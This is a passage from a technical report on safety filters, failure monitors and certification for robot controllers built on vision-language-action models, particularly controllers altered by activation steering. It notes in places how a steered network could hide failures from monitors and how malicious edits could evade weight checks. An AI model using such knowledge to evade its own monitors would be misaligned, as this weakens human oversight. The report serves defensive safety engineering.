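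AEGIS examines the scene only at the start, so its estimate goes out of date if the obstacle moves. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, describe a filter called KNOWS that updates at every step. It uses an attention head, a unit in the network that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. The researchers compared the heads in π0.5 and found one that gave strong weight to the object the arm was heading for. KNOWS reads that head, treats every other object as an obstacle and tracks them all with a separate detector. If the head's output is ambiguous, KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle. If no safe command exists, it stops the arm.

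*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS to cover the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, and follows the obstacle with a fast image-tracking method. The table gives simulated results for all three filters with π0.5, averaged over the tasks in each test. The tests differ in how they define collisions and move the obstacles, so the rows show each filter's effect but can't be used to rank them.

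| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Fixed | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| KNOWS | Moving | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Agarwal's filter | Moving | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |

These filters prevent more than half of the collisions with little or no average loss in task performance. AEGIS even raised task success, partly because an arm that knocks things over often blocks its own way. But more than a quarter of episodes still ended in a collision, far more than the word "guarantee" suggests. AEGIS sometimes misidentified the obstacle or underestimated its size, and AEGIS and KNOWS leave everything above the gripper unprotected. Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

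KNOWS's advantage is also limited to moving obstacles. A filter that used only the obstacle's starting position had collisions in 70.8% of episodes when the obstacle moved. When the obstacle was stationary, that filter had a somewhat lower collision rate than KNOWS (20.8% against 27.4%), although the filter had exact information about the obstacle from the simulator. KNOWS also uses 49 of the 50 milliseconds available for each command, so it would miss the deadline on a slower computer.

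Agarwal's filter has a more serious gap. If it can't find a safe command, it sends the network's original one, so the protection disappears when the robot is in most danger. On a physical arm, the filter still reduced the episodes in which the arm touched the obstacle from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. The arm completed its task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without it.

These three filters check only the immediate effect of a command. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested how well a predictive filter would work with a perfect model, by using the simulator to predict itself. The filter runs the VLA's next ten movements in a copy of the simulation. If they would push another object, press too hard or tilt a carried object too far, it tries 15 alternatives from the same VLA. If all 15 look unsafe, it tries lifting the arm.

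On a suite of long tasks, the share of π0.5's episodes without a violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0% with the filter, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. In 44% of the cases where the VLA's first choice was unsafe, none of its 64 candidates was safe. A version of the filter that skipped these candidates and went directly to the lift came within 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's safety, though it completed slightly fewer tasks. This supports the Simplex idea that a simple backup can provide most of the protection.

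Real robots don't have a perfect model. When Bolla added a typical error of about 3 mm to object positions, the filter lost 70% of its benefit on one suite and 34% on another. Learned models could recognize dangerous situations but were barely better than chance at telling which candidate movement was safe. The simulator version also took 5 to 8 seconds to compare candidates, while the robot needed a decision every quarter of a second.

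### When the layer does the damage

A component between the controller and the actuators can cause an accident by itself. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that pushed the nose down, without a command from the pilots, when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor on Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A false sensor reading activated the same software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 157 people died.

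Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle as the certification rules required, and it issued its own commands instead of limiting the pilots', so it was not strictly a safety filter. But it failed in a way that any constraint layer can, by acting forcefully on a false measurement. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and activates only once per event.

Auto GCAS is an example of a more cautious design. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its requirements rank "do no harm" first and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions. The system doesn't activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off.

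A layer can also do harm by holding back a command that the machine needs. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that Uber had programmed the car to suppress emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard. The delay gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and the human operator time to take over.

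Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication that summarized the findings, reports that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but recognized an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before. *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the car was traveling at 40 miles per hour at that point. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road, it would have hit her at about 10 miles per hour, according to the stopping-distance formula. If it had braked that hard after the one-second delay, it would have hit her at about 37. In fact, the car only began to slow gradually.

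Uber's delay was meant to keep false alarms from making the car brake suddenly. Auto GCAS faced the same problem, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers also made it wait, but they based the delay on how much time remained before a recovery became impossible, whereas Uber's one-second delay was the same however close the pedestrian was. An Auto GCAS activation counts as a nuisance only if it happens with more than 1.5 seconds to spare.

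### A filter around a steered controller

If its assumptions hold, a filter keeps the machine within its limits whatever the network outputs, even when an internal edit has made the network worse. The edit can still degrade any behavior that the limits don't cover.

For example, with h₁ clamped at 0, the balancing robot's lean grows by 10% at every step. A filter that keeps the lean at or below 4 does nothing until the next step would exceed that limit, then strengthens the correction just enough to hold the lean at 4. This prevents a fall but doesn't return the robot to upright, and a bump of more than 1 will push it too far to recover. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds explicit stability requirements to predictive filters, since keeping a system within its limits doesn't ensure that it returns to its target.

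A filter can also stall a robot whose controller is working normally. If the goal lies directly behind an obstacle, the network keeps commanding the robot forward and the filter removes the forward motion. Neither component plans a way around, so the robot stops. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) calls these stopping points asymptotically stable equilibria, which means the robot returns to them after a small push.

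In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with the wrist and forearm protected. Some of those episodes would otherwise have involved a collision, so the increase is partly an improvement. AEGIS also sometimes pushed the arm higher than it had been in training, and π0.5 then behaved erratically and couldn't return to the task. Recovery could be harder if an internal edit had already moved the model's activations away from their usual values.

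Switching designs can also chatter, which means they switch repeatedly between the network and the backup controller. In the example of the robot approaching a person at 1 m/s, suppose the network always proposes keeping the current speed. The Simplex monitor first switches to full braking at 0.3 m. It brakes for three steps, lets the robot coast for one because it has slowed enough, then brakes for two more. The robot stops safely, 1 cm from the person, but repeated switching wears out actuators and can shake a load loose. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "latched" design that stays with the backup until the machine meets a separate release condition. Barrier functions avoid most chatter because they change the command gradually.

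A filter can conceal a bad edit by preventing accidents even as the network gets worse. Engineers can detect this by recording how often the filter intervenes. Agarwal's filter changed about a quarter of the commands from an unsteered π0.5. If an edit raised that share to half, it would be making the network more dangerous even if the number of collisions stayed the same.

The filter also has to remain independent of the network. The filter in KNOWS isn't independent, because it uses one of π0.5's attention heads to identify the target object, which it then doesn't treat as an obstacle. An edit that changed that head's output could make the filter ignore a glass it was supposed to protect. This risk is an inference, since none of the four studies of VLA filters tested a steered model. A team could avoid it by using a separate network to identify the target.

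### Reading activations without changing them

Engineers can also monitor activations for signs of trouble without changing them. The robot then behaves exactly as it did in testing until an alarm stops it or hands control to a backup.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes a monitor called MIND that tracks named features while the robot works. For example, if the gripper is about to close but the "gripper near the bowl" feature is inactive, MIND can report that the gripper is closing too early. On π0.5, a failed attempt got a higher alarm score than a successful one about 99% of the time. Monitoring the full activations distinguished failures from successes about as well but produced twice as many false alarms. MIND doesn't include a way to recover from failures.

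Scores like these can be misleading because successful attempts usually end early, while failed ones run until time is up. A monitor can look accurate just by raising an alarm on any attempt that takes too long. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared published monitors with a clock that uses no sensors. On one task, the clock had a balanced accuracy (the average of its scores for failed and successful attempts) of 97%, against 71% for a visual monitor called FIPER. On 816 new attempts with a GR00T model, the clock scored 96.5% under one rule for ending attempts and 50%, no better than chance, under another.

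Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established that these monitors give useful early warnings, or that acting on the warnings helps. An alarm based only on elapsed time can't warn of a collision two seconds into a task. Li and colleagues note that MIND's researchers compared it with an alarm based on the length of successful attempts, which is a partial safeguard against mistaking elapsed time for a sign of failure.

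Park and colleagues found some evidence of a real early signal of success. They measured how strongly their attention head focused on the target, using only the beginning of 80 attempts, before the arm had picked anything up. Compared with a failed attempt, an attempt that later succeeded had the higher value about 89% of the time.

A monitor fitted to activations from an unedited network would need new tests on a steered robot. An edit could set off constant alarms, or it could hide a failure by holding a monitored feature at its normal value.

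### Steering through instructions

A team can also change a VLA's behavior by changing its instructions. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (*Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, 2026) trained a small vision-language model to watch the camera images and give a frozen π0.5 new instructions as the task progresses. They generated 16 variations of each sequence of instructions, tried them on the robot or in simulation, and trained the small model on the ones that worked best.

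New wording can also make things worse, so the researchers added a second component that predicts whether steering will help. The system steers only if the prediction exceeds a threshold, and otherwise keeps the original instruction. The researchers set the threshold using predictions from cases in which steering did harm. If a team accepts a 10% error rate, it sets the threshold so that only 10% of those predictions exceed it. In settings like those used in training, the complete system improved π0.5's performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65% on a physical arm.

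The error rate holds for new situations only if they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. "Harm" here means a lower chance of completing the task, so a change of wording that makes the robot faster and rougher could count as harmless. The system uses only the first camera image to decide whether to steer, so a person who walks up later doesn't affect the decision.

Even so, calibrated refusal would be useful to add to internal edits, because most of them stay on whether or not they help. Reverting to the original instruction also returns the robot to a policy that engineers have tested, though that policy may be unsafe.

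A more basic limit of instructions is that the VLA may not respond to them or may lack the skill they require. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' test with the full coffee mug, changing the prompt helped, but their internal edit helped more.

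## Could a controller with internal edits be certified?

For low-risk uses, a regulator could probably certify a controller that has one fixed, well-tested edit, on the same terms as any other neural network. A controller that operators can steer freely is much harder to certify, because it has no fixed behavior to test.

### What certification requires

Certification is a formal decision that a product meets the safety rules for its use. A public authority, or an inspection company it has approved, usually makes this decision. Manufacturers of many industrial machines, and of cars in the United States, declare compliance themselves, but they need similar evidence in case a regulator or a court challenges them.

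Engineers first write requirements for what the machine must do, and trace each one to the part of the design that fulfills it and the tests that check it. They test the machine over a stated range of operating conditions, such as load, speed and lighting. They record the exact version of every component they tested. When they change anything, they do a change impact analysis to work out what the change could affect and which tests to repeat.

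Ordinary software can be traced to its requirements because a programmer writes each line for a reason, but nobody can trace a single weight in a neural network to a requirement. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, therefore proposed "learning assurance" in a concept paper of March 2024. This approach relies on evidence about the training data, the learning process and the trained model's performance across its operating range. Engineers freeze the model after training, and the evidence applies to that frozen version. An internal edit changes the model's behavior without changing the frozen weights.

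### Safety data with no correct value

Aviation already has rules for data that changes what software does without changing its code. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls a file of such data a parameter data item. According to a short paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a user group for the standard, engineers must show that every element of the file has the correct value and that the file contains nothing the requirements don't define. For all but the least critical software, they must also show that their checks covered every element.

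A steering vector and its strength fit this description well, but they would not easily meet the rules. An engineer can derive a maximum speed of 200 knots in a conventional file from the strength of the structure. A steering vector for OpenVLA contains 4,096 numbers, and no requirement determines what the 2,317th should be. Engineers can only show that the vector as a whole has the intended effect. They would also struggle to show that it contains nothing extra. Häon and colleagues' "slow" neurons, for example, may have mixed careful movement with getting stuck.

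Each run with the edit on uses all 4,096 numbers in the file at once, so a single test technically covers every element. Full coverage is therefore easy to achieve but not very informative.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1000* discusses a related problem, in which a company fills in the parameter file during manufacturing or maintenance, after the software has passed certification. A steering vector that a customer creates for a robot already in service would be a harder case, because an inspector can't tell what the vector does from its values.

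The version record for an edit has to include the vector, the layer, the token positions, the strength, the conditions for turning the edit on, the version of the network, and the way the software writes the result back. That last detail determined whether some of Grant and colleagues' models could do their tasks at all. The robot's log should also record the state of the edit at every step. Otherwise, accident investigators who run the saved camera images through the saved weights will get different commands from the ones the robot carried out.

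### Every setting is another controller

EASA's concept paper allows engineers to convert a trained model to another format or optimize it for a particular computer if they confirm that its behavior stays the same within stated tolerances. An optimization that affects behavior has to go back to the learning stage and be verified there. An internal edit changes behavior on purpose, so by this logic each setting of the edit would need the same verification as a newly trained model.

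Engineers can limit the work by treating the edit's strength as another operating parameter. The concept paper calls for performance tests that cover all pairs of operating parameters. Suppose engineers test five values of each of ten parameters, such as payload, delay and lighting. These form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations in total. Including the edit's strength as an eleventh parameter, also tested at five values, adds only 250 more, and one test scene can cover dozens of combinations.

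However, testing pairs can miss faults that need three conditions. The balancing robot from the stability calculations has a stable loop under any two of these conditions, but not all three: an edit that scales h₁ by 1.4, one step of delay, and a payload that raises the gain by 8%. Engineers who know that an edit changes the gain should therefore test it with everything else that affects gain or delay.

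The same paper requires tests of "stability", meaning that small disturbances in the input, such as sensor noise, don't change the output too much. This is different from the stability of a feedback loop. Clamping h₁ at 0 makes the balancing robot's command seven times less sensitive to noise in the measured lean, so the network would do better on this test even though the robot would fall over.

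Geek+'s table of approved features is easier to test than free steering because it has a finite number of entries. But a vision-language model chooses the entry, so engineers would have to certify that model's choices too.

### A label is not a specification

A label such as "gripper above object" describes when a feature is usually active, whereas a specification defines in testable terms what the robot must do when someone changes that feature. For example, a specification might read, "With the edit on, the arm shall carry a full cup no faster than 0.2 m/s, and shall spill from no more than one cup in 1,000."

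One edit made Swann and colleagues' arm hit the basket. A specification for that edit would have had to state what the arm should do if its gripper was empty. EASA regards explanations of how a model works as useful to developers, certifiers and accident investigators, so labels can support a certification argument. They can help engineers decide which tests to run, but they don't replace test results.

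### The aviation rules today

None of the aviation rules on changes, parameter data or model versions mentions edits to activations. DO-178C dates from 2011, long before researchers began steering large networks this way.

FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable way to meet US airworthiness rules, but not the only one. The document also requires a change impact analysis whenever a manufacturer modifies previously approved software. FAA's *AC 00-69*, a guide to good practice, includes configuration data in that analysis, especially if the data turns functions on or off. An edit that makes a robot arm skip a grasp would be an obvious example of turning a function off.

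EASA lists four kinds of change to an approved model: a new place of use, a new function, new development tools and a new computing platform. An edit that adjusts an existing function doesn't clearly belong to any of them. The more serious obstacle is that EASA will initially accept machine learning only at assurance level C or below, which excludes the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Aviation software has five assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety.

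The limit is stricter for unsupervised learning, which EASA will at first accept only at level D. SAEs learn without labels, so an edit that needs an SAE running on the aircraft could fall under this limit. Engineers might avoid the limit by using the SAE only on the ground to find a direction, then storing that direction as a vector. The SAE would then be a development tool, and EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

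An unedited VLA would already be hard to certify under these rules. It usually runs on graphics processors, for which EASA says specific guidance is still needed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a February 2026 paper, notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

EASA is developing more detailed rules. In November 2025 it published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 it released for comment a third version of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that act without a human present (EASA, 2026).

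The industry is also writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft, with a later target of December 31, 2026. A separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

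Another route is ASTM F3269, whose current approach dates from 2021. It describes how to put a trusted monitor and a backup around a function that is too complex to verify, as in the Simplex architecture. This suits a steered network because the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor. But EASA does not yet allow manufacturers to lower the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component, so they may get less certification credit for a monitor in Europe than they expect.

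### Vehicles and medical devices

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a road vehicle's electronics malfunction. It has rules for calibration data, the numbers that engineers set after building the software, and a steering vector would closely resemble such data. But when attention steering moved Alpamayo-R1's planned path toward another vehicle, the network ran as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI.

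UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires the developer to write and maintain a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies, so a developer could include an internal edit but would have to justify it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes to the software, the tests each change must pass, and the likely benefits and risks of each change. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The maker of a surgical robot could list a particular edit and its permitted strengths in such a plan. Adding a vector that the plan doesn't list would require a new application or an amended plan.

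These documents regulate changes in general terms and don't single out edits to activations.

### Machinery and the EU AI Act

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, advises against using AI to correct faults, and against software that reconfigures itself while running, at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. An internal edit doesn't quite fit either description, but an assessor would probably be just as cautious about a safety function whose network changes during use. Manufacturers usually avoid the problem by assigning the safety function to a separate, simpler device.

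That choice also matters under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation gives no technical definition of the term. A frozen network with a fixed edit doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, but CTRL-STEER's learned regulator is closer to the borderline because it keeps adjusting the edit while the robot moves.

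The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) comes close to restricting live steering directly, because it prohibits operators from changing a control system's settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. It also requires a record of interventions and of new versions of safety software to be kept for five years. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the regulation's safety requirements apply to AI even though there are no harmonized standards for AI under it yet.

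The EU's AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" to regulate changes. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. An edit that the provider described and tested in that assessment would therefore not count, but a steering vector that a customer adds later could.

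Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. An electricity company that steered a safety controller it had bought could become responsible for the controller's compliance. The amended Act, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to share its documentation and known failure modes with the new provider and give it access for testing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is drafting guidelines on substantial modification, which may settle which changes count as substantial.

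These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can keep selling an older model of a system after these dates without meeting the new requirements, unless they significantly change its design, which adding an editing interface could do.

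The same law removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, which already didn't apply to aircraft and road vehicles. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Until it does, manufacturers of steered robots can't know exactly what those requirements will be.

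### How much testing is enough?

If a robot has the same chance p of failing in every rollout, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 50 rollouts,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The robot arm in Buurmeijer and colleagues' experiment chose the banana over the fork in all 50 attempts, but its true rate of choosing the fork could still be about one in 17.

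For a machine that runs continuously, engineers count failures per hour. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. To demonstrate a given average time between failures, they therefore need about three times that many hours without a failure.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots running nonstop |
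|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 3 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 125 days |
| Below 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | About 3,400 years |

IEC 61508's lowest safety level for continuous use allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is about one in a billion hours. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, or about 474,000 hours if one failure occurs.

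These figures assume that the controller stays the same. If engineers change the vector partway through, they can't simply add the hours from before and after the change. They also can't assume that a strength between two tested ones is safe, since Jin and colleagues saw success collapse within a narrow range of strengths.

An edit that is rarely on needs less dedicated testing. Suppose an edit is on 1% of the time and is allowed to cause at most one failure in 100,000 hours. That limit equals one failure per 1,000 hours with the edit on, which takes 3,000 hours to demonstrate if the edit is always on during testing. Collecting those 3,000 hours in normal service would take 300,000 hours. The dedicated tests also have to reproduce the situations that turn the edit on, which may be the difficult ones.

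An independent filter can reduce the testing much further. If the edited network gives a dangerous command less than once in 100 hours, and the filter misses fewer than one such command in 1,000, the combined rate is below one in 100,000 hours. To show this, the network must run for 300 hours without giving a dangerous command, and the filter must stop all of about 3,000 dangerous commands. Each result has 95% confidence, so the combined result has at least 90%.

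This calculation is wrong if both parts can fail for the same reason. If one dangerous command in 100 results from a camera fault that also keeps the filter from detecting the danger, the combined rate could be one in 10,000 hours, ten times the target. The camera-based filters for VLAs also miss far more than one danger in 1,000. A laser scanner that stops the arm when someone comes too close is a more realistic basis for this argument.

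### Protecting the editing interface

Anyone who can change a controller's activations can change what the machine does. A manufacturer therefore has to protect the editing interface as carefully as the software that commands the motors. Checking the weights for tampering won't reveal a malicious edit, because editing activations doesn't change the weights. An engineer also can't tell a malicious vector from a legitimate one by reading the numbers, because both look meaningless.

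Existing rules for software updates offer a starting point. For software that airlines can load themselves, the FAA requires manufacturers to protect against corruption and incomplete loading, provide a way to verify which version is installed, and prevent anyone from accidentally enabling the loading function in flight. Under similar rules, a steered robot would accept only digitally signed vectors and load them only while stopped. Turning on a vector that is already loaded and tested is less risky, but the robot should still check who requested it and keep a log.

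The filter should run on separate hardware that the editing interface can't reach. An attacker who took over the interface could still make the robot do its job badly, but would have to defeat a second system to make it exceed its limits. If a product doesn't need live edits, the manufacturer can avoid this risk by building the fixed edit into the network and removing the interface before sale.

### A safety case for one edit

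Suppose a café wants a robot arm to carry full coffee mugs from a machine to a counter. The arm often grasps them by the rim, and the manufacturer wants to add a steering vector that makes it prefer the handle. A limit on speed or position can't change which part of the mug the arm prefers, which is a reason to consider an internal edit.

The safety case shouldn't depend on the edit working, because Buurmeijer and colleagues' arm sometimes grasped the rim even with their edit on. The manufacturer should therefore assume that some mugs will spill, and put a barrier and a drain between the arm and the customers. It then mainly has to show that the edit doesn't make the arm unacceptably dangerous at this workstation, even if it calls the edit a performance feature. Under the amended AI Act, software that only improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's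 health.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot uses the edit that engineers tested | A signed record of the vector, layer, strength and network version, which the robot checks at startup | A change that the record doesn't include |
| The edit is on only in tested conditions | Conventional code that turns it on only at this workstation, when a scale detects a full mug | A different mug, or a scale that reads wrongly |
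| The edited network rarely gives a dangerous command | 300 hours with the edit on and no command that the filter had to stop | Lighting, crowding or wear outside the tested range |
| The filter stops dangerous commands | 3,000 deliberate challenges without a miss | A sensor or power supply that both systems share |
| The off switch restores the original network | The same commands as the unedited network, from the same images and random seed | Software that keeps some of the edited activations in memory |

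The filter in this example limits speed, force and distance from people, but it doesn't detect spilled coffee. The manufacturer would have to count spills separately, with the edit on and off, and show that the barrier contains them.

Besides testing the off switch in software, engineers should test it in every phase of the arm's movement, including halfway through a grasp, because the arm may be holding a full mug when someone presses it. A sensible design would bring the arm to a controlled stop, turn the edit off, and let the unedited network continue only after a person has checked the mug.

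The manufacturer also has to decide in advance what would reopen the safety case. New network weights, a moved camera or a new type of mug would each require a change impact analysis. A rise in the number of commands the filter stops would also require one, even if nobody has been hurt.
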